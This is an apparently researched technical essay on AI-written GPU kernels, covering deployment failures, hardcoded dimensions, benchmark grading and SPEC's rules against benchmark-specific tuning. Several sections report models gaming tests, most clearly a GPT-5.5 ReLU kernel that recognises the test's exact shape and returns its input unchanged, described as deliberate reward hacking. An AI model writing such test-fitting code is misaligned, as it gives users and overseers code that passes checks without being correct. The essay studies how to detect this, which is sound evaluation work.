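Oliaro and colleagues had five AI agents write replacements for the kernels that production software uses in these models. Two were general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. KDA and AKO are systems that direct such agents through several rounds of work, and Dr. Kernel is a smaller model trained to write kernels. Together they ran for about 6,900 hours. A kernel counted as a *winner* if it was correct on every selected case and on average at least as fast as the production kernel. This test was harder than KernelBench's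 because it used several shapes, all taken from actual use.

The next step was to put each agent's winning kernels into the complete models. Every agent had produced two sets of kernels, one written independently and one in which larger components built on the agent's own smaller ones. With five agents and 11 models, this made 110 deployments, of which only 22 ran correctly without changes.

Where a deployment failed, Oliaro and colleagues removed the kernel responsible and tried again. Adding up their counts gives 245 removals with an identified cause:

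| Agent | Crash while running | Conflict with the compiler | Wrong output | Hang or failed import | Kernels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 56 of 107 |
| Claude Code | 19 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 178 of 365 |
| KDA | 14 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 338 of 364 |
| AKO | 33 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 239 of 391 |
| Codex | 47 | 23 | 8 | 2 | 129 of 333 |
| Total | 127 | 84 | 27 | 7 | 940 of 1,560 |

Of the 245 lost kernels with a listed cause, 127 (52%) crashed on shapes from the running model and 84 (34%) had compiler conflicts. The agents lost another 375 kernels with no cause listed in the counts. Most or all of these seem to come from the 24 deployments that produced no working combination within the allowed number of attempts. If those kernels failed for other reasons, the true proportions are different.

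Ten of KDA's 22 deployments ran unchanged, compared with 12 of 88 for the other four agents. KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds a planning stage and a reviewer. On the isolated kernel tests, Claude Code had done as well as KDA or better. So part of the problem lies in how an agent works and checks its code, and the isolated tests didn't reveal that part.

Of the 71 winners that replaced an entire layer of a model, 26 became incorrect even on the selected test cases once the same agent's smaller kernels were running inside them, so new shapes did not cause these failures.

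### A crash doesn't prove a hardcoded dimension

Oliaro and colleagues don't say how many of the 127 kernels that crashed had hardcoded sizes. Some may not have, since a kernel that reads every dimension from its input can still crash at a new shape.

As described earlier, a kernel can fail at an untested size because a row is too long for shared memory or a wide load uses a misaligned address. A kernel that launches one block per row also fails if the input has no rows, because CUDA rejects a launch with zero blocks. If a kernel numbers the cells of a tensor with signed 32-bit integers, they overflow after about 2.1 billion cells, which a tensor with 4096 columns reaches at 524,288 rows.

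Each of these programs relies on a limit that the programmer never wrote down. The fix is to remove the limit or state it in a guard. Replacing constants with variables wouldn't help, because none of the programs contains the size of the test input.

A hardcoded kernel can also run at a new size without crashing. The unchecked row sum, for example, has both dimensions hardcoded but doesn't crash when given a 33rd row. The number of crashes can therefore be higher or lower than the number of hardcoded kernels.

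The compiler conflicts also have mixed causes. In one of the published examples, kernels called C++ code that torch.compile couldn't trace, a problem unrelated to shape. In another, kernels for rotary embedding, an operation that encodes each token's position, specialized a batch dimension that the compiler needed to keep variable.

A guard that makes a kernel safe when it runs by itself could cause a conflict of this second type inside a compiled model. If torch.compile traces the guarded row sum with an input of 32 rows, the shape comparison makes the resulting graph valid for 32 rows only. A serving program that needs one graph for all batch sizes can't use it, and if an engineer has declared the number of rows as variable, compilation may stop with an error. Engineers can usually avoid this by registering the whole function, including the guard, as a single operation that the compiler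 doesn't trace into.

### Wrong, crashed or slow

The harm from a failure at a new size depends mainly on whether anyone notices it. When a kernel crashed a model, its name often appeared in the error message and Oliaro and colleagues could simply remove it, but when the outputs were wrong, they had to search for the faulty kernel by switching off groups of kernels.

When a running service crashes from an illegal memory access on an NVIDIA GPU, the program normally has to restart, so every request it was handling fails along with the one that had the unusual shape. But the operator knows that something went wrong and roughly when.

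Some of the wrong outputs in these tests were obvious on inspection. The image generator FLUX produced pictures containing only texture, and Oasis, which generates video of a game world, returned NaN. The kernels involved had passed every isolated check. But a language model that loses one token from a long batch might still produce fluent text, and nobody would notice the fault without a reference output to compare it with.

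Even a comparison with a reference can miss errors at rare shapes. Oliaro and colleagues run the production version twice to measure how much its outputs vary on their own. They then score each request from 0 to 1 for how closely the new output matches the production output, and accept the model if the average score is at least 0.9. Suppose a kernel is completely wrong for the 5% of requests with unusual lengths and perfect for the rest. The average score is 0.95, so the model passes. Some of the 22 successful deployments could contain such a kernel.

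The same fault can also raise an error on one machine but not on another. Veit cites a study in which about 1,700 out-of-range index accesses raised errors on NVIDIA and Intel chips but not on an AMD chip. Code that crashes in a test on one type of GPU may therefore give wrong numbers to users of another.

A correct fallback replaces both outcomes with a slower call. That is usually the least harmful of the three, but it can eliminate the speedup that justified using the kernel. On GLA, a language model with a simplified form of attention, Codex's independently written kernels gave acceptable outputs after the removals, but the model did only 0.74 times as much work per second as it did with the production kernels. One of KDA's sets slowed OpenFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins, to 0.62 times its normal rate. Yet each kernel in these sets had been at least as fast as the production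 version on average over its test cases.

Oliaro and colleagues don't trace these slowdowns to particular kernels. The benchmark's averaging could explain some of them, because it weights each selected shape equally, however often the model uses it. Suppose a kernel is twice as fast as the production version at four shapes and half as fast at the fifth. Its geometric mean speedup is 1.52, so it counts as a winner. But if the production kernel spends 90% of its time on the fifth shape, the new one takes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 / 2 = 1.85 times as long to do the same work.

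## Is a dimension copied from the test a hack or an optimization?

People can disagree about which sizes a kernel has to handle even when they agree about what its code does. Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford published an example in July 2026. Two AI judges labelled two generated kernels as hacks because each contained a dimension copied from the test, but the researchers overruled both verdicts.

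### Two loops with a copied length

GPT-5.5 wrote both kernels. The first is for a KernelBench problem that starts with a convolution, which produces 64 numbers, called channels, at each position of an image. Several more steps transform these numbers. The last step adds up the exponentials of the 64 numbers at each position and takes the logarithm, leaving one number. GPT-5.5 fused the steps after the convolution into one kernel, which in simplified form looks like this:

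```
combine(x):
    C = number of channels in x
    for each image position, in parallel:
        total = 0
        for c in 0 .. 63:                 # the test has 64 channels
            if c >= C: break
            total = total + exp(steps(x, c))
        out = log(total)
```

The whole problem, including the convolution, ran 2.2 times as fast as in PyTorch. With 48 channels the loop would stop early and the result would still be correct, but with more than 64 the kernel leaves out the extra channels and gives no error.

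One of the steps divides the channels into 16 equal groups, so the first channel count that fails is 80. If all channels contribute equally, the output is then too low by log(80/64), or about 0.22. With 128 channels it is too low by log 2, or about 0.69. Both errors far exceed the tolerance of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues used, so one test with 80 channels would probably have exposed the problem.

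The second kernel is part of a complete image-recognition model that uses attention. An attention layer first multiplies each input vector by several weight matrices, a step called *projection*. Each number in the result is a sum of *E* products, where *E* is the length of the input vector.

```
project(x, w):
    E = length of x
    total = 0
    for j in 0 .. 127:                    # the test sets E to 128
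        if j < E: total = total + x[j] * w[j]
    return total
```

This model ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch. However, 128 is only the test's setting, and the reference defaults to 512. At the default length, the model would sum only the first 128 products and omit the other 384.

That makes the second kernel harder to defend. Nothing in the first problem's reference suggests a channel count other than 64, but in the second problem, the 512 was in the code in GPT-5.5's prompt.

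### The judges' specification and the researchers'

Both kernels came from an audit of 453 generated kernels, all of which were faster than PyTorch and had passed hidden tests that changed the input values but kept the shapes. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each read the reference, the kernel's source code and the measured speedup, then labelled the kernel as legitimate, as one of several kinds of hack, or as uncertain. Of the 453 kernels, 405 were labelled as hacks by neither judge, 42 by only one and six by both. The researchers reviewed those six by hand and agreed that four were hacks.

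Zhang and colleagues instructed the judges to consider whether a kernel is "correct for arbitrary inputs, not just the specific shapes or value ranges" in the test. By that standard the judges were right about both loops, and GPT-5.5 was faulting its own work. Zhang and colleagues reversed the verdicts because their own criterion was "stricter than the benchmark requires" and because a human CUDA engineer would have used the same technique. In effect, they used two specifications in one audit.

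A specification can be defined by the set of inputs, *D*, for which a kernel's output must match the reference's within the tolerance. The judges included in *D* every shape and value that the reference accepts, whereas the researchers included only the tested shape, with any values.

One of the four verdicts they upheld fits neither specification well. The operation is a cumulative product, which replaces each number in a row with the product of all the numbers up to that point. The test used rows of 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1. Within about 150 numbers, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent and rounds to zero. GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops processing a row once the product reaches zero.

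This made the kernel 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. On rows whose product never reaches zero, the loop runs to the end, so the kernel is not wrong there, as Claude argued it would be. Once a product is zero, multiplying it by any finite number leaves it at zero, so stopping early can give a wrong result only if an infinity or a NaN comes later in the row. The kernel's speed does depend on the test's values. One thread handles each row, so the kernel would probably be slow on rows that never reach zero.

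The table compares these kernels with the ReLU kernel described earlier, which returns its input unchanged if the input has the test's shape:

| Kernel | Tested shape, test's values | Tested shape, any finite values | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-channel loop | Correct | Correct | Wrong above 64 channels |
| 128-wide projection | Correct | Correct | Wrong above a length of 128 |
| Cumulative product | Correct | Correct | Correct |
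| ReLU shortcut | Correct | Wrong for negative numbers | Correct |

Under the researchers' specification, the two loops pass and the ReLU shortcut fails, which matches the researchers' verdicts. The cumulative product also passes, but the researchers called it a hack. Under the judges' specification, the two loops and the ReLU shortcut all fail.

The audit doesn't show how often generated kernels contain copied dimensions. Zhang and colleagues counted a case only if both judges objected, and they don't describe manually reviewing the kernels that both judges cleared. They report that the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contain incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance.

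### Does the speed need the constant?

Zhang and colleagues defend the 64-channel loop. They argue that GPU code gets much of its speed from known dimensions, so a benchmark should reward models for using them. They write that testing at other shapes would measure "robustness to shape changes rather than optimization quality."

They give three reasons for the 2.2x speedup. The compiler can unroll the loop completely, it can keep the intermediate values in registers, and the kernel does all the steps in one pass without writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory. They argue that if the kernel read the loop's length at run time, the compiler couldn't unroll the loop and might have to move values to slower memory, which would lose much of the benefit.

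They don't report a timing for that version, so their results don't show how much the constant contributes. At least one of the three reasons doesn't require the constant, because a single pass works with any number of channels. The register argument also looks weak, because the five intermediate values they list are single numbers, and a loop can reuse the same five registers for each channel. Only complete unrolling clearly requires the constant.

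Setting the length at run time would cancel the speedup only if it made the whole problem 2.2 times slower. Collins and colleagues measured a difference of about 20% between fixed and open dimensions on image models. With the same loss here, the kernel would still be about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. This estimate is rough, because their compiler was handling whole models and a short loop may benefit more from unrolling. Timing the kernel with a fixed length and with a run-time length would easily settle the question.

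Even if a constant dimension made the code much faster, it could still be a parameter in the source, with `combine<64>` compiled for this model and `combine<128>` for another.

The objection to testing other shapes is strongest if the grader also measures speed at those shapes, since a kernel tuned for 64 channels may be slow at 80. A grader can avoid this problem by checking correctness on one set of inputs and measuring speed on another. Zhang and colleagues do this with input values. Their hidden tests multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1 to look for wrong answers, while the timing uses only the original inputs. If a grader did the same with shapes, a kernel with a guard and a fallback could pass and keep nearly all of its measured speedup.

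The argument does have force against adding such a test without notice, because a KernelBench prompt doesn't ask for code that handles other shapes.

### What would a guard cost?

The 64-channel kernel could keep its constant and still be safe:

```
guarded_combine(x):
    if number of channels in x != 64: return reference(x)
    return combine_64(x)                  # the same loop, without "if c >= C: break"
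```

The original kernel compares its channel counter with `C` up to 64 times at every image position. If the guard ensures that `C` is 64, the programmer can delete that comparison from the loop, so adding the guard might even make the kernel slightly faster.

The guard itself compares two whole numbers on the main processor before the GPU starts. Suppose this takes a full microsecond, which is a generous allowance. In the original KernelBench, some operations were so short that a microsecond would have mattered. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later enlarged the problems so that they run for several milliseconds:

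| Operation | Original time | Guard's share | Enlarged time | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.013 ms | 7.7% | 6.97 ms | 0.01% |
| Sum | 0.0148 ms | 6.8% | 5.41 ms | 0.02% |
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 ms | 0.3% | 3.81 ms | 0.03% |

The shares in the table are one microsecond divided by the running time. At the enlarged sizes, the guard would add less time than the normal variation between runs. Kernels that last only a few microseconds are common in production, and a guard could matter more for them. Even then, it often wouldn't cause a delay, because the CPU can run it while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

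For these two kernels, the check doesn't have to run on every call. The channel count and the vector length are model dimensions, so the code that builds the model could compare them with 64 or 128 and choose the right kernel before any timing starts.

The fallback takes more effort to write than the guard. In a benchmark, the original PyTorch code could serve as the fallback, as in `guarded_combine`. But if the grader screens for copied reference code, the model would have to write a second, general kernel. That extra work may be why a model leaves the fallback out, but it doesn't affect the speed of the specialized code.

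### The ReLU kernel has a guard and a fallback

It would be tempting to conclude that a copied dimension is acceptable if the code checks for it and has a fallback. The ReLU kernel satisfies both conditions:

```
relu_shortcut(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 393216): return x     # the shape used in the test
    return correct_relu(x)                     # a working CUDA kernel
```

The test has no negative values, so returning the input gives the right answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that varying the shape can't expose this kernel, because every other shape goes to `correct_relu`. Negating the test's values exposes it, since the correct output is then zero but the kernel returns numbers as low as −1.

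A guarded program is correct only if the fast code is correct for every required input that the guard accepts, and the fallback is correct for the rest. `guarded_combine` meets this condition because the loop handles every input with 64 channels. The ReLU kernel fails it because the guard checks the shape, while the shortcut depends on the values.

Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate reward hacking and say the model included the fallback to pass tests at other shapes. The fallback is weak evidence of deliberate hacking, since a careful engineer would include one too. The guard is stronger evidence, because it checks the tensor's shape, which can't show that the values are positive, as the shortcut requires. The only apparent reason to check for this exact shape is to recognize the test.

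A guard that checked the right condition, that the tensor contains no negative numbers, would remove most of the speedup. The tensor holds about 1.6 billion numbers, or 6.4 GB. The H200 can move 4.8 TB per second to or from its main memory, so reading the tensor takes at least 1.3 milliseconds. An ordinary ReLU reads the tensor and writes a new one of the same size, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. With the check, the operation would therefore be at most about twice as fast as an ordinary ReLU when there are no negative numbers. If there are any, and the ReLU starts only after the check finishes, the two together take 1.5 times as long as the ReLU alone.

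At a 374x speedup, the shortcut must have taken about 7 microseconds, including the time to compare both dimensions. So checking the shape takes little time compared with a kernel that runs for milliseconds, but checking the values can take half as long as the operation the check is meant to avoid.

The shortcut has another fault that a value check wouldn't fix. PyTorch's ordinary ReLU returns a new tensor, but this kernel returns the input itself, so a later step that overwrites the output also overwrites the input.

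### SPEC's rule for compilers

Compiler developers have argued about similar cases for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes collections of programs that companies use to compare processors and compilers. These companies can't normally change the programs, but they can choose the compiler and its settings. A company that sells both processors and compilers therefore has a reason to tune its compiler for SPEC's programs in particular.

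In its rules for the 2017 collection, SPEC (2020) treats a published result as a claim about the methods behind it. Those methods must generate correct code for a class of programs larger than the benchmark and must also improve performance for such a class. SPEC concedes that it is "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between a legitimate optimization that happens to help the benchmark and one that exclusively targets it.

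SPEC applied this rule to Intel's compiler in early 2024. One affected result, for an xFusion server, first appeared in April 2023. According to a note in the January 2024 version of that report (SPEC, 2023), the compiler sped up one benchmark, a program that converts XML documents, with a narrowly applicable transformation that used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset." SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimization but kept the old ones in its database for historical reference.

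Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that the note was added to more than 2,600 results. It also cites an estimate by the website Phoronix that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9%. That score is the geometric mean of ten benchmarks, so if the whole gain came from the XML program, that program would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10 ≈ 2.37).

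ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers whose processors have nearly identical cores. The newer server had a higher clock speed and was faster on nine of the ten benchmarks, but slower on the XML program. Its compiler no longer contained the optimization. The servers differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the optimization's effect exactly, but it fits SPEC's finding.

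SPEC objected that the method was too narrow to help other programs, not that the compiler produced wrong output. Every published run has to give the expected answers, and these runs did.

SPEC (2026) has a more detailed rule for the collection it released in May, and the committee responsible includes Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. SPEC now bans what it calls a *benchmark special*, a method tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that it wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written, real programs. The ban covers "magic numbers," or constants chosen to suit the benchmark.

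Some evidence is enough to count against a method, such as its dependence on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation. A company can defend a method by showing that it makes part of an independent, real program more than 1.75% faster, comparing the median of ten runs with the method to the median of ten without. If both sides or neither can show their case, the committee looks at less decisive signs. For example, it counts against a method if a run-time check is so specific that no real program is likely to satisfy it, and in the method's favour if a similar constant would be close to the best choice for some real program.

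### Applying the rule to the kernels

SPEC's rule covers methods that a compiler applies to many programs, but a KernelBench kernel is itself the program. The closest comparison is to treat GPT-5.5 as the compiler and ask whether what it did would help anyone outside the benchmark.

The technique in the two loops would pass easily, because SPEC gives loop unrolling as an example of an optimization that applies broadly even if the best settings differ between programs. The sizes would probably pass too, because 64 channels and vectors of 128 numbers are common in real models. GPT-5.5 also read both sizes in the task it had to translate, as a compiler reads a constant in source code, so it didn't need to recognize a benchmark it had seen before.

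It might still be difficult to show that the 64-channel kernel speeds up a real program, because its sequence of steps is unusual and an independent model that uses the same sequence may be hard to find. That would be a weakness of the benchmark problem, not of specializing to 64 channels.

Correctness is less straightforward. The 64-channel kernel is correct for any model that uses this sequence with at most 64 channels, which is a larger class than the benchmark. But a compiler that cut every loop off after 64 passes would be useless, even if it handled shorter loops correctly. SPEC deals with this by publishing two kinds of score. For the *base* score, testers must compile all programs in the same language with the same settings, and the compiler may not rely on unsafe assumptions. The rules ban settings that tell the compiler to assume something it can't establish from the source, because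 a program that violates the assumption could crash or give wrong results. For the optional *peak* score, testers can tune each program separately. They may also use some smaller number types that are safe only if the input data stay within a certain range, provided they disclose this.

Hardcoding 64 without a check is a promise of this kind. GPT-5.5 didn't state the limits of its two loops. If it had, they could qualify for a peak score, by analogy with SPEC's rules. With a guard and a correct fallback, they could also qualify for a base score.

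The ReLU kernel would fail under either score because it gives wrong answers for ordinary inputs. It would also fail as a benchmark special because it combines a very specific run-time check with knowledge of the test's data. SPEC allows run-time checks that exploit mathematical identities, such as skipping a multiplication by 1. A kernel that checked for negative numbers and skipped ReLU when it found none would qualify for that exception. So would a compiler that removed a ReLU directly after another ReLU, because the first one's output is never negative. Both verify that the shortcut is valid, whereas the GPT-5.5 kernel checked only that its input had the test's dimensions.

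The cumulative product is the closest of these kernels to the Intel case. Its answers are correct for finite inputs, but its speed depends on rows whose running product reaches zero early. Under SPEC's rule, anyone defending it would have to find a real program with such rows and show that the program runs more than 1.75% faster. KernelBench doesn't require such evidence, so a kernel can receive the full reward for its speedup even if it would make no real program faster.

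## Which checks tell useful specialization from code that only fits the test?

SPEC can leave a disputed optimization to a committee, but a training run produces too many kernels for a committee to review. In the main run of Baronio and colleagues, each step covered 8 tasks, with 16 parallel attempts per task and 4 versions of the kernel per attempt, for a total of 512 kernels per step and about 20,000 over 40 steps. Most checks therefore have to be automatic, and they shouldn't reject specialization that would be useful outside the test.

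A grader can change the input's values or shape, time the kernel at other shapes, hide the dimensions from the model, recompile the source for other dimensions, or have a person or an AI judge read the code.

### New values at the same shape

Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests require a kernel to match the reference on the original inputs and on three altered versions of them. Tripling the inputs can expose overflow, multiplying them by 0.01 can expose careless division, and negating them exposes code that assumes positive numbers.

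On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models tested had written a kernel that passed the ordinary test but failed a new one. Negative numbers exposed the most failures. Of the 35 problems, 26 were single operations, and excluding the failed kernels lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations from 1.37x to 1.17x.

Some failures were honest mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses precision when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original numbers but as high as 0.236 on the tripled numbers.

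A grader has to include negative numbers in a tensor of the test's own shape. Trying other shapes can't replace this check, because the ReLU shortcut runs only at the test's shape.

Testing with more random inputs of the same kind finds few additional faults. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 838 published CUDA kernels written for KernelBench tasks. With five random inputs per kernel, it accepted 548, rejected 177 and could not decide on the other 113. A separate run with 32 random inputs found faults in only 3 of the 548, while inputs with deliberately chosen values, such as very large numbers or mostly zeros, found faults in 136. One of these kernels applied ReLU in place, overwriting the negative numbers in its input, which no test without negative numbers can reveal. Other faults may never matter in practice, such as handling infinities differently from the reference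 when the inputs are almost too small to represent.

Another 362 of the 548 failed only when Li and colleagues asked for 16-bit numbers, and 359 of these didn't run. The researchers counted the 362 separately because nobody had established that the kernels were supposed to support 16-bit numbers. The same applies to shapes. A kernel that rejects a size outside its task has a limit, but that limit is a fault only if the task's requirements make it one.

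Testing with five random inputs took about 1.5 minutes of machine time per kernel, and the full set of tests took 4.7 minutes. For 20,000 kernels, that would be roughly 500 hours with the five inputs and 1,600 hours with the full set. All the tests that counted used the task's own shape, so the results don't show how the kernels behave at other shapes.

### Planted faults as a test of the grader

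A grader's developers can find out what it misses by making small changes to working kernels and counting how many of the faulty versions it accepts. This is called *mutation testing*.

For *KernelMutate*, Li and colleagues made 1,646 altered versions of 90 CUDA kernels, each with a single change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or a boundary check moved by one. They discarded 571, mostly because the original kernel had failed its own check. Five random inputs caught 539 of the remaining 1,075. Further searching exposed 77 more faulty versions, or 12.5% of the 616 known to be faulty. Inputs with chosen patterns of values exposed 69 of those 77.

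Another 450 versions never showed a difference. Some of these changes may be harmless. Others may matter only at another size, which the searches could miss because they mainly varied the values. For example, removing a mask changes nothing when the blocks fill the row exactly.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, worked on a larger scale. They planted 10,303 faults in correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and found an input that proves the fault for 7,384 of them. KernelBench's own test missed 16.9% of these:

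| Kind of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus turned into minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Wrong axis or stride | 14.4% |
| Boundary | Missing mask, dropped last block | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Threads don't wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Precision | Result stored with 16 bits | 78.6% |

KernelBench's sizes divide evenly, so the code for leftover pieces never runs and the test misses many boundary faults. The overall rate depends on which faults the researchers planted, so it doesn't predict how often a language model's mistakes get through.

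Du and colleagues also scored the stricter test of Zhang and colleagues, which caught 8.5 percentage points more of the faults than KernelBench's test did. New input values contributed 4.0 points, and a tighter tolerance for numerical differences contributed the other 4.5. Multiplying the inputs by constants can't reveal faults that appear only at another size. Du and colleagues say the same of faults in leftover blocks and index arithmetic generally, which is too sweeping because KernelBench's ordinary inputs already caught 77% of the boundary faults.

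A loose tolerance can let wrong code pass no matter which input values the test uses. One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row's outputs add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, and KernelBench accepts errors of up to 0.01. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes. It would also pass Zhang and colleagues' test, which has a tolerance of 0.001, because the largest output is below 0.00001 even when the inputs are tripled.

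More extreme input values can also make a test reject correct kernels. Two correct kernels can add the same numbers in different orders and so round differently, and the discrepancy grows with the size of the numbers. Du and colleagues found that inputs of mixed sign, multiplied by 300, made a correct kernel fail on sums of 4096 products. Tests using their reconstruction of an input generator from *The Correctness Illusion* rejected correct kernels 107 times.

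Choosing test inputs well catches more faults than adding more inputs. With two selected inputs per problem, Du and colleagues caught 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults they had not used to select the inputs. KernelBench's five random inputs caught 83.1%.

### New shapes, for correctness only

One check compares outputs at other sizes but times only the original shape. It catches the unchecked row sum and, if the sizes include odd ones, a missing mask. A kernel that uses its specialized code only for the original shape, with a correct fallback for other sizes, keeps its speedup.

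New shapes can also expose errors that have nothing to do with hardcoding. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel that the model Kimi K2.6 wrote for hinge loss, with a speedup of 8.3x. Hinge loss is the average of max(0, 1 − prediction × target), where each target is 1 or −1. The test uses a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of predictions. The reference pairs the targets with the columns, but the kernel pairs them with the rows. Averaged over a billion random predictions, the two results differ by about 0.00001, so the kernel passed all four value tests. The error is obvious on a small input, such as predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 in the first row, 0.2 and 0.3 in the second, and targets of 1 and −1, where the correct answer is 0.825 and the kernel returns 0.875.

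A grader should record whether a kernel gave the right answer, stopped with an error or silently gave a wrong answer. If the grader counts every error as a failure, the strict row sum, which stops with an error on other shapes, fails along with the unchecked one, even if the deployment never needs another shape.

Most of the effort in testing other shapes goes into finding valid ones. In the problem with the 64-channel loop, the number of channels must be a multiple of 16, so a test with 65 would break the reference too. Changing a model dimension also means building new weight matrices. A grader can easily end up without shape tests, even when they were planned. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) planned tests that included new shapes, but their software substituted another ordinary random input whenever a task's input generator didn't support a change. When they tried the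 system on 12 kernels with planted faults, it caught 10 by their outputs and missed two, one of which was specialized to a single shape. Fourteen of the 16 tests on that kernel were the task's usual random inputs with new seeds. The researchers don't settle on a cause for the miss, but those 14 tests could hardly have exposed the fault.

### Timing at held-out shapes

Timing a kernel at shapes unavailable during tuning measures how well its speed carries over to new inputs. *KernelShift*, the benchmark for ordinary processors, scores kernels this way.

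Timing kernels at several row lengths can reverse their ranking. Suppose a guarded kernel runs twice as fast as the reference at 4096 columns and matches its speed elsewhere, while a general kernel is 1.3 times as fast as the reference everywhere. The guarded kernel is faster at 4096 columns, but over five row lengths, including 4096, its geometric mean speedup is 1.15, below the general kernel's 1.3. Both kernels are correct, so the better choice depends on how often each length occurs in deployment.

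Timing the kernel at held-out shapes would also expose the ReLU shortcut, because its 374x speedup disappears at any other shape. An average could still hide this, so the grader should check the speedup at each shape. If the kernel only matches the reference's speed at four other shapes, its geometric mean speedup over all five is still 3.3x.

The cumulative product that stops at zero needs a different test, which is to time it on new values. Tripling the numbers would have kept the product from reaching zero, but it would then typically have grown to infinity after about 900 numbers. Zhang and colleagues discard tests in which the reference returns infinity, and one of the two they discarded was for this operation. They also time only the original values, so their grader would have missed the slowdown anyway.

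KernelBench times a kernel over 103 runs, which take about 1.5 seconds at 15 milliseconds each. Noise is a bigger problem than running time, especially at small shapes. For *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues first timed each reference against itself and discarded the speedup if the result was unstable, which ruled out 394 of 577. Only 17% of the references that took under half a millisecond passed, compared with 57% of those that took at least 2 milliseconds. They used a shared machine whose clock speed could vary, so a dedicated machine should give more stable timings.

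### Hiding the dimensions from the model

If the prompt leaves out the input sizes, a model can't copy them into its code. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the four problems where they had confirmed a hack. They removed the input generator and every size from the prompt, kept the reference code, and described each input by the names of its dimensions, such as batch size and sequence length. The models wrote new kernels, and none repeated the earlier hack.

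This is weak evidence. There were only four problems, and the researchers chose them because a hack had occurred. They don't report what happens if the models try again with the original prompt. The new prompt also withheld the range of the values, which the cumulative product relied on, and added descriptions written by hand. For the hinge loss, clearly describing which dimension the targets belong to might have been enough to fix the error.

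The trial also doesn't show whether hidden dimensions prevent hardcoding, because Zhang and colleagues left out the two kernels with copied loop lengths, having classified them as legitimate.

Without the sizes, a model can't write a constant loop length, reserve exactly enough shared memory, or choose a tile that fits the output. Zhang and colleagues keep sizes in the prompt for this reason, but they don't measure how much speed is lost without them or report the speed of the four new kernels. The loss probably varies between models. The two open-weight models that Redko and colleagues studied changed their settings little with the input size, so they might lose little. A model that uses the sizes well would lose more, but it could recover part of the loss by leaving the dimensions as compile-time parameters or by timing several settings at run time.

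Test sizes withheld from a model may not stay hidden. KernelBench is public, so a model may have seen its problems in training, and a model that receives error messages can learn a tensor's shape from them. Hiding the sizes also doesn't test whether a kernel works at other sizes. If the grader uses a single shape that divides evenly into blocks, a kernel without a mask still passes.

The cost is moderate. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to only four problems because each one needed a handwritten description.

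### Recompiling the same source for other dimensions

A grader could instead allow constant dimensions but require the source to work for more than one shape. The model would submit code with the dimensions as parameters, like `sum<COLS>`. The grader would compile it for the test's shape and measure its speed, then compile it for other shapes and check the outputs.

This works especially well for the disagreement about the 64-channel loop, because `combine<64>` would keep the constant that Zhang and colleagues defend. A kernel with 4096 hardcoded throughout its source would fail, and a kernel without a mask would also fail if the grader includes an odd size.

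Recompiling doesn't show that a kernel is safe to call, since `sum<4096>` still has no guard. The grader also needs to test a mismatched input, unless the surrounding software guarantees that each program receives only its own shape. The ReLU shortcut also passes at every size if the test has no negative numbers.

The time needed to compile for extra sizes depends on the compiler. Du and colleagues needed about 200 seconds to compile a kernel through PyTorch's usual route for custom code and 0.084 seconds with NVIDIA's run-time compiler. Compiling for five more sizes would therefore add about 17 minutes with the first and less than half a second with the second. The grader also has to state which dimensions the source must support, because a good design for rows of 4,096 may be impossible for rows of 131,072.

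### Reading the code

Reading the code can reveal problems that running it doesn't, such as a guard that checks the shape when the shortcut depends on the values, or a kernel that never runs. One program in the *KernelMutate* collection, for the image model MobileNet, contained a CUDA function, but its main path called only PyTorch. It passed all 24 tests that counted because they compared one PyTorch result with another. When Li and colleagues ran the CUDA function itself, it returned a 32×224×224 tensor instead of a 10×32×112×112 one. The programmer had left out the batch dimension and forgotten that the operation halves the image's height and width.

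Searching the source code for suspicious words is much less reliable. For *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues searched for signs of reduced precision and got 122 matches. Of the 19 they examined, all in kernels that had passed the audit, 16 were ordinary code for handling number types and two were comments. A search for 4096 would have the same problem, since the number could be a dimension, a tile size or part of a correct guard.

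An AI judge can follow the code's logic, but its verdict depends on its instructions. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged 34 kernels that Claude accepted, mostly over how the kernels handle NaN and other edge cases. Listing the required shapes and values in the judge's instructions would settle most of these disagreements in advance, along with the dispute over the copied loop lengths. A judge can still overlook a missing mask, so its approval can't replace tests.

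Human reviewers have the same difficulty. Two people independently reviewed 120 kernels for *KernelAudit* and disagreed about 29 of them, often over whether a kernel had openly declared its use of a library. People also can't read 20,000 kernels, so human review is best reserved for the highest-scoring kernels and those on which other checks conflict. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, even after running every automatic check.

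### Three separate obligations

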